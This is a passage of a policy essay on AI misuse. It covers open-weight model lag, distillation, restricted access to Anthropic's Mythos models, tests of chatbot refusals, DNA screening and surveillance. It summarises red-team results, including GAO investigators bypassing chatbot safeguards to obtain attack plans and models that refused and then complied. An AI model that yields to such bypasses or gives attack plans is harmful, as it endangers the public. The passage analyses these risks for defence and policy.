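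Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking. *How far behind are open models* compared benchmarks whose questions are public with benchmarks whose questions are meant to stay private.

| Source | Test | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days |
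| Raschka | General ability, best US open-weight model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

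There is no clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI found that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed.

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shortest lag estimates are too short. Developers of open-weight models may train them, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions. Testing could also explain part of the difference. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, which sometimes run them slightly badly. Righetti's model would need a comparable estimate of the lag in helping a novice in a laboratory, but nobody has published one.

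All these figures measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, but a hospital's security staff want to know how long it will take for today's best closed model to have a free equivalent. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Closed models may also be further ahead than they appear, because companies can have a capability privately for months before they sell it.

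A capability can spread through distillation as well as through theft and publication. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so a paying customer can copy some of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

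Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, protecting weights is much less useful than *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes, because selling access to a model gives away part of what the security protects. A company can largely avoid this by not selling the model to the public. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public sale because of the model's hacking ability, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

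Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken decision to wait costs only some months of benefit.

### Judging an open release

A model may add almost nothing to what people can already do, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to publish it. The usual way to decide is the six-step marginal-risk framework from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). A finding from Epoch AI shows how the steps work. In October 2026, its researchers reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

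1. Identify the threat. A criminal might attack Firefox users before their browsers update.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models. Skilled attackers could already study published fixes themselves.
3. Describe the existing defences, which include automatic updates.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The low price suggests that more people could attempt such attacks, but not how many would.
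5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Firefox's developers might shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.
6. State the assumptions, for instance that safeguards on closed models would have stopped the same criminal.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing studies of misuse, including studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers had addressed different steps of the framework. For example, a study showing that a model gives dangerous information is weak evidence about marginal risk if the researchers never checked what a search engine would give.

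The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model before its release in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical questions about biological risk. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little compared with them, though OpenAI still concluded that it could add some new biological capability.

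If each developer uses the latest open-weight model as its baseline, the standard loosens with every release. Suppose each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the one before. No single increase looks serious, but together they double the attacker's chance, since 1.15^5 is about 2.01. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would show the total increase, which governments need to know. But it would also count help that attackers could already get from the first four models as risk from the fifth. Developers need to know how much risk their own release adds.

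Openness also has benefits to weigh against this risk. People can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to a company, adapt it to a specialised task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, an advocate of openness, describes speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a program that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

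Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks such benefits are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

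Some of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most capable models. A cassava program that fits on a phone doesn't help anyone make a virus, and restricting the strongest models would not affect it. Security researchers and companies with confidential data would lose more, since they want a model close to the best. For most of them, a delay of several months would be harmful but not disastrous.

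### What the time is worth

If a capability eventually spreads anyway, containment delays the harm by roughly the length of the lag. Righetti's main AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Delaying that harm by 93 days would avoid about 3,000 deaths, and ten months would avoid about 10,000. If the intent rate is thirty times lower, as in Righetti's appendix, the same delays would avoid about 100 and 330 deaths. These estimates assume that nobody can misuse the closed models in the meantime and that society does nothing useful with the delay.

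The delay helps most against people like the indebted programmer who attacks hospitals for money. While only a few companies have a model that is good at finding security flaws, defenders can use it to fix them. When she gets an equally good model six months later, many of those flaws will have been fixed. She will look for hospitals that haven't updated their computers, so the benefit depends on how many hospitals have updated theirs.

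Delay alone does much less to stop the technician. He needs a model good enough for one successful attack, even if better ones exist. He also doesn't need to act this year, so if the first sufficiently capable open-weight model appears in March instead of the previous December, he starts in March. Some people like him may give up or die in the meantime, but others will take their place. The delay makes him less likely to succeed only if people use the extra months to build defences against the disease.

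The lag hinders the dismissed officer who wants to rule if he is an outsider with an open-weight model, because he is months behind the government he hopes to overthrow. But if he works for a company or ministry that has the strongest model, his opponents are months behind him, and a longer lag gives him more time to act before they catch up.

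## Restricting who may use the strongest models

Until an open-weight model catches up, an outsider who wants to misuse the strongest AI has to get it from the company that made it. The company can make misuse harder in several ways. The mildest is to have the model refuse dangerous requests, and the strictest is to let nobody outside the company use it.

### From refusals to no release

With refusals alone, anyone may use the model, but it declines to help with certain things. Companies often add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. These measures are enough to stop people who ask once and give up. They hardly affect the dismissed officer, since planning a timetable or drafting a proclamation looks harmless. The indebted programmer is also hard to stop, because she asks the same questions about a hospital's network as the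 people the hospital pays to test it.

A company can also monitor use and close suspicious accounts. This works fairly well against the programmer, whose crime takes weeks and leaves a long trail. But a ban may not keep someone out, since they can open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

Monitoring is much less useful against the retired technician, because people like him are rare. Suppose a model has 100 million users and ten of them are trying to make an epidemic virus. That is 0.1 per million, within the range Righetti assumed. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 will flag nine would-be attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, so reviewers would read about 11,000 innocent people's conversations for each would-be attacker's. If 10,000 of the users were extortionists, the same monitor would flag 9,000 of them, and about one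 flag in twelve would be correct.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade. They also deter people who fear arrest, so the programmer would have to use somebody else's passport or go elsewhere. The technician would pass the checks because he has no criminal record, and they wouldn't deter him because he doesn't mind if the police learn his name after his death.

Applicants to a vetted programme must give a professional reason as well as a name. The technician has no employer and no project to describe, so he would probably fail. But Bruce Ivins worked in biodefence and would probably have passed, and the officer might have passed too if he had applied before his dismissal.

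In a staged release, the company starts with a few trusted users and admits more as its safeguards improve or as defenders repair what the model could attack. All three outsiders have to wait, which again hampers the programmer more than the technician. Withholding the model altogether stops all three unless someone steals the weights or publishes an equivalent, but it doesn't stop the company's own insiders.

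### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic applied most of these measures to one family of models. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled people could still beat the model at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

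Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The first to receive it were eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

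On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, but they included power, water, health care and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

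A week later anyone could use a version of the model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, from Anthropic, describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers, while Mythos 5 went only to the Glasswing organisations, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When a Fable user asks about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seems to be distilling the model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

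Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. Fable therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The case for general release rests on how well the new safeguards resist jailbreaks. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of requests, and found none, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic's system card calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is a reasonable standard for a product on general sale, but someone with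 one harmful task needs only a jailbreak that works for that task.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access for every customer to be sure of complying. According to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after export order*, the order came after someone found a way around the safeguards, but the weakness was limited and other companies' models shared it. Anthropic later restored both models.

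Access to Mythos then widened in steps. In August Anthropic built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This restricts what people can do with the model as well as who can use it. In October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, and security teams now apply for the one that suits their work. The Glasswing organisations moved into the Specialized Access tier.

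At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still splits access between the two versions. The newest Mythos model, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 30 November the company also opened it to verified security teams in the US public sector, through an Amazon cloud service for government. Everyone else can use Fable.

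Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as converging on selective access for their best hacking models. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was already running in June, when Anthropic's wider programme was still pending. Anthropic had begun by picking large organisations, and only later let security professionals apply systematically. The blogger George Liu, who had enrolled in OpenAI's programme, calls Anthropic's version similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* and notes that it accepts vetted individuals as well as organisations. Accepting individuals is fairer to freelance researchers, but it makes vetting harder because they have no employer to vouch for them.

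### Whether refusals hold

Most people will only ever meet the mildest of these restrictions, and two tests in 2026 suggest that it is weak.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users, as Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, and got a feasible plan from each chatbot. Two of the plans were for a bombing meant to kill many people, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, each took less than 12 hours. Each time, the safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

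GAO says that none of the information was new and that the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. If so, getting past the refusals took far less time than the chatbots saved, and they gave uplift despite their safeguards. But GAO had no comparison group working with a search engine, so the weeks or months are an estimate, and nobody carried out the plans. The test also produced only one plan from each chatbot, which is enough to show that the safeguards can fail but not how often they do.

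The results alarmed Senator Maggie Hassan, who said that without action by Congress a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when — not if" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). Her warning goes well beyond what GAO tested, since an attacker needs more than a plan.

Tech Against Terrorism ran a broader and shallower test. It put nearly 2,500 prompts to 27 models, one question at a time, with no second attempt after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives these results:

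- The models refused outright in 57% of cases.
- In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway.
- Around a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. ICCT describes this as a third of the models, but it is a share of responses.
- Two open-weight models without their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

These figures describe open-weight models more than the products most people use. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the same test, 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and four were closed. If every model got the same number of prompts, leaving out the two models without safeguards would raise the refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%, so those two don't explain the poor average.

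The models were most careful about explosives, refusing about 80% of requests, but they refused only about a third of requests about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of guns. Many real attackers use knives and guns, though someone planning a stabbing has little need for a chatbot's help. The user's stated purpose also made a large difference. With the technical content unchanged, the models helped in 17% of cases when given one purpose and 42% when given another. A model can't check whether a stated purpose is true, which is the best argument for vetting the user instead.

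Claude was among the safest models in this test, yet GAO's investigators also got an attack plan out of it. These results are compatible because a single question measures how a model treats someone who gives up at once, whereas GAO's investigators had hours. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound because it used single questions, tested only in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list.

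Neither test provides much evidence about Fable 5's safeguards. GAO did its work in the spring, before Fable came out in June. Fable's classifiers also focus on hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, so they may not cover a plan to shoot at the electrical grid.

### Which attacker a test assumes

Zhang argues that a safety test means little unless the testers say in advance whom they are imitating. He read the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they describe the attackers they worry about in very uneven detail. The start-up Magic specifies an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, three months and $1 million. Others use undefined labels such as "low-skilled", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all.

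This makes results hard to compare, because each test measures from what Zhang calls "a different zero". Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies have identical models, which raise a first-year student's chance of completing a task from 1% to 5% and a trained biologist's from 40% to 60%. If the first company tests students and the second tests biologists, the first will report that its model makes success five times as likely, and the second one and a half times. Someone reading both reports would think the first model far more dangerous. In percentage points, the second would look more dangerous, with a gain of 20 for the biologist compared with 4 for the student.

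His remedy is to describe the assumed attacker by six attributes before testing starts, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before they run it. Each attribute has four or five tiers. He gives two worked examples, a radicalised graduate researcher acting alone and a criminal group of five:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
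| Skill with AI | Types prompts | Extends what anyone can do with AI | Runs own models | Builds tools around models |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | Some expertise | Knows the concepts |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | Large institution | Alone | Small informal group |
| Equipment and facilities | What the public can get | Large permanent facilities | University laboratory | Its own dedicated set-up |
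| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months | A day to a week |

The researcher and the criminals call for different tests, even though someone might describe both as "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang would ask trained biologists to try planning tasks with the model. The criminals know little about their targets, so he would test whether the model supplies the missing knowledge over several sessions.

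The tiers are still somewhat vague. Zhang's table lists the researcher among people who run their own models, but he describes the researcher as having hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the lowest tier.

The scheme is still useful for interpreting existing results. For instance, Active Site's volunteers would rank about the same as the technician on knowledge, lower on time and higher on facilities.

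All six attributes describe what an attacker can do, not what they want. This omission matters when choosing between restrictions, because the technician and the programmer could have nearly the same profile, yet an identity check would deter her and not him.

### What restriction costs

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders, together, to remove most of the risk that a very helpful AI would add. Most of the burden of these measures falls on people with no bad intentions.

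The most direct drawback is blocked research. The classifiers affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist might lose Fable's help in nearly every session while a novelist never notices them. Anthropic admitted at the launch that it would block some harmless requests, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The loss could be considerable, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster.

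However, a blocked user still gets an answer from a very capable model, and a researcher who passes the vetting can have the block lifted. An established laboratory therefore faces mainly paperwork and delay, but a student without a supervisor, or an amateur with a good idea, may never pass the vetting. Safeguards can also improve with use. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that it changed its safeguards and its rules on keeping data in September in response to customers' complaints.

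Those rules are part of the second drawback, the loss of privacy. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through another company's service. Identity checks mean that a company also holds users' passports and employment details. People tell the models about their illnesses and marriages, so these checks raise more privacy concerns than showing a passport to open a bank account.

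The best argument for keeping the data is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, each of which looks harmless alone. A company that deletes the data immediately can't detect them. Anthropic also promises not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers have to trust Anthropic on most of this. A law firm that is unwilling to do so can use a weaker model, though its work will suffer somewhat.

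Restriction also favours defenders who are already strong. Two months into Glasswing, about 200 organisations had access to the model, and the 150 newest came from only about 15 countries. A hospital in another country may have to defend itself against the same extortionists with worse tools. The June order went further and cut off every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider how they would establish their users' nationality.

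Poorer countries can't easily make up the difference themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how people deploy AI. A government without such arrangements would struggle to vet its own defenders, or to persuade an American company that it had.

The reply is that a repair protects everyone who uses the software. When Glasswing's partners fix a flaw in Linux, a server in Lagos benefits as much as one in London, once somebody installs the update. Wider access also might not produce many more repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that models now find so many flaws that the bottleneck is checking, reporting and patching them. This is a good answer for widely shared software, but it doesn't help a ministry whose custom tax system no Glasswing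 partner will ever examine.

This leaves a few companies deciding who counts as a legitimate defender. They also sell the product, so they have a reason to declare it safe, and *Guardrails Under Test* criticises developers for marking their own safety tests against standards they set. Anthropic moved quickly from no public release to Fable 5. Its engineers may have solved a hard problem quickly, or commercial pressure may have lowered its safety standards. The published tests favour the first explanation, but Anthropic chose which tests to publish.

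A company can see how people are misusing its model and tighten a classifier the same day, which no regulator can do. Government control has its own problems. In June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off the defenders Glasswing was meant to help, over a weakness that other models reportedly shared. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that projects like Glasswing might be best run by an independent body. Such a body would face the same hard cases, but it wouldn't be selling subscriptions, and a hospital that a company had turned down could appeal to it.

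## Law, policing and society's defences

A rule about who may use a model matters much less once anyone can download another that is just as good. Defences that act on DNA suppliers, flawed software, plotters or outbreaks still work, because they don't depend on controlling who has a model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should put most of their effort into these defences.

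Toner argues that a government can track who is building the most powerful AI by watching a few enormous data centres, because the best model of the day costs more to train every year. Preventing anyone from having a model that can guide a novice through making a virus gets harder over time, because matching a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

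Toner therefore treats the time between the first closed model and its free equivalents as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Modest restrictions lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, and better testing does so by giving earlier warning. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Active Site's trial then found little benefit from that year's models, so she may have dated the start too early, but preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

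Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that keeping a capability scarce depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. To keep the capability scarce, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit paid access too, and they expect the necessary controls to grow with every generation of AI. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

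Their best evidence is the history of software security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with automated testing, better updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, and anyone could still buy a computer. Free programs have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

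The comparison with older tools is weaker for the newest AI. Those tools found a flaw and left the rest to a skilled user, whereas the agent tested in April 2026 solved whole challenges for people with almost no knowledge of security. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers may regain the advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

They also explain why so little has happened. Resilience needs legislators, several agencies and thousands of hospitals and towns to act, while a president can restrict a handful of companies alone. Some private money has arrived. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

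### Screening DNA orders

Someone who learns from a model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence still has to obtain the DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, described by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and run orders through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

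That penalty deters people who have a grant to lose, and the retired technician has none. NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. In Righetti's model, most of the risk now comes from biologists with doctorates, the people most likely to hold federal grants, but this changes once AI gives novices a lot of help. The policy therefore suits the present danger better than the one AI might create. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, and NTI wants a merged version that covers every supplier.

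*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal Science, reports three American specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the rules to make misuse harder, though he finds some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply only in the United States and that biologists have other ways to alter DNA.

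The objection about geography may matter less over time. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have similar screening initiatives.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those do it well, someone who picks a supplier at random will face an effective check 72% of the time. Someone who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the checks entirely, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information from outsiders. A refused customer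 can try elsewhere, as a chatbot user can, but each attempt risks another report to the FBI.

### Noticing an outbreak sooner

Screening would have done little to stop Bruce Ivins, because he already worked with anthrax. When prevention fails, the number of deaths depends on how soon doctors notice the disease and what they have ready to respond with. In a hypothetical outbreak where infections double every four days, a monitoring system that detects the disease 12 days before hospitals would lets the response start three doublings earlier, with an eighth as many people infected.

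The United States is not well prepared for biological threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses COVID-19 as a test of American disease monitoring under strain, and treats the ability to trace an attack to its source as a deterrent.

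The risk of being traced would deter a government, or an extortionist who hopes to spend the money. It wouldn't deter the technician, but he does fear failure. If he believed that hospitals would contain the outbreak within weeks, he would have less reason to spend his savings on causing it, so good public health might discourage him even though the threat of prison wouldn't. This is speculative, since nobody has studied how such people weigh their chances.

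Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics. That makes them unusually safe investments given how little anyone knows about intent. If Righetti's intent rates are thirty times too high, a measure that only stops attackers is worth a thirtieth of what it seemed to be, but a stockpile of masks keeps its value against ordinary influenza.

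### The PHP race

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2026 security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models, found two critical flaws and reported them. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

When a software fix is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then try to exploit it before everyone installs the fix. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed how cheaply an open-weight model can turn that knowledge into an attack. AI can make these attacks far more damaging without making them more sophisticated, because faster development leaves sites less time to install the fix. If half of the sites still exposed install it each day, a criminal who needs ten days to build an attack will find about 0.1% of sites still open, while one who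 needs a single day will find 50%.

Word of the PHP flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

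At least one working attack existed within five days of the fixes, but defenders seem to have avoided the most serious harm. AI helped them by finding the flaws before any known criminal did. Five days is a short time to judge by, though, because a thief who copies data quietly may go unnoticed for months. Taking a site partly offline also disrupts its services, which the BBC can tolerate more easily than a hospital whose appointments are online.

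Quick repair works best against the indebted programmer, who has no particular victim in mind. It helps less against someone who wants to disable a specific ministry and will wait for its staff to make a mistake.

### Preventive policing

Bostrom doubts that defences of this kind would be enough if technology ever made mass destruction very easy. Deterrence wouldn't be enough even if the police caught every culprit, because some people don't care about getting caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

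Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk of a technology being used to devastate civilisation by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers that would take, and the threshold could be one or thousands. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude across a range of three to six. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if the threshold lies between the halved number and the original one. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the chance of that is about 5% to 10%. The estimate applies only to the devastation of civilisation. For smaller attacks, halving the number of attackers would still roughly halve the number of victims.

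Bostrom's general solution is for states to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. In the extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

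Bostrom also considers locking people up when unreliable evidence suggests a more than 1% chance that they will destroy a city. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 prisoners could be innocent. He thinks the public would accept something close to this after a few cities had been destroyed.

The obvious danger is that whoever controls the cameras could abuse them. They would be extremely useful to the dismissed officer, because they would show him every accomplice who wavered and every general who planned to resist. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional, and that even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it, but he doesn't claim that this would work. He also doesn't say whether the benefits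 outweigh the dangers.

He considers a surveillance system before any such technology exists because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, and the system would take years to build. But the same reasoning would justify building it even if the discovery never came.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If harsher policing turns more people against humanity, governments will respond with even harsher policing. Ćirković would rather deradicalise people and map future technologies so that researchers can avoid the most dangerous ones.

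The vicious circle is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. None of the four people whom Righetti regards as closest to epidemic terrorism lived under a totalitarian government, though that may partly reflect which countries keep open records. The objection about tyrants is stronger, because there have been many tyrants in history.

Bostrom also lists much milder steps, such as background checks in certain biological laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Ordinary detective work is another mild step, but it depends on plots taking time. Someone who spends a year buying equipment gives neighbours and suppliers a year to notice. If AI shortened that to three months, the police would lose most of their chances to discover the plot, even if the number of plots stayed the same.

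### When a company should call the police

An AI company may see a plot before anyone else. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had eight months' warning but decided the messages did not amount to "credible and imminent planning".

AI companies need a threshold for reporting users to the police, because far more people write about violence than commit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company closes 1,000 accounts in a year for violent content and that five of those users will later attack someone. If it reports them all, the police receive 200 names for every attacker. If it reports only the 100 who described a target or a method, and these include four of the five attackers, the police receive 25 names for each, which is a manageable number of visits. With a much lower threshold, people with violent thoughts would also learn to take them to an open-weight model, where nobody would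 see them.

The weakness of OpenAI's test is that it requires a threat to be "imminent". That suits a threat to kill someone tonight, but the plots that give the most warning are by definition not imminent. The technician would spend months on his project and might not meet the test until it was too late. For threats of mass killing, a better test would be whether the user seems to mean it and has described a target or a plan, however distant the date. The idea for bombing a shopping centre might well have met that standard, though nobody can know whether a police visit would have changed what happened in Tumbler Ridge.

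Motive affects how well reporting works. Police who receive an extortionist's account details also have victims, payments and logs to follow. The technician may have committed no crime yet, so police can do little beyond talking to him and watching what he buys. If the person misusing the model runs the company, an employee has to be brave enough to report it.

### What the new laws require

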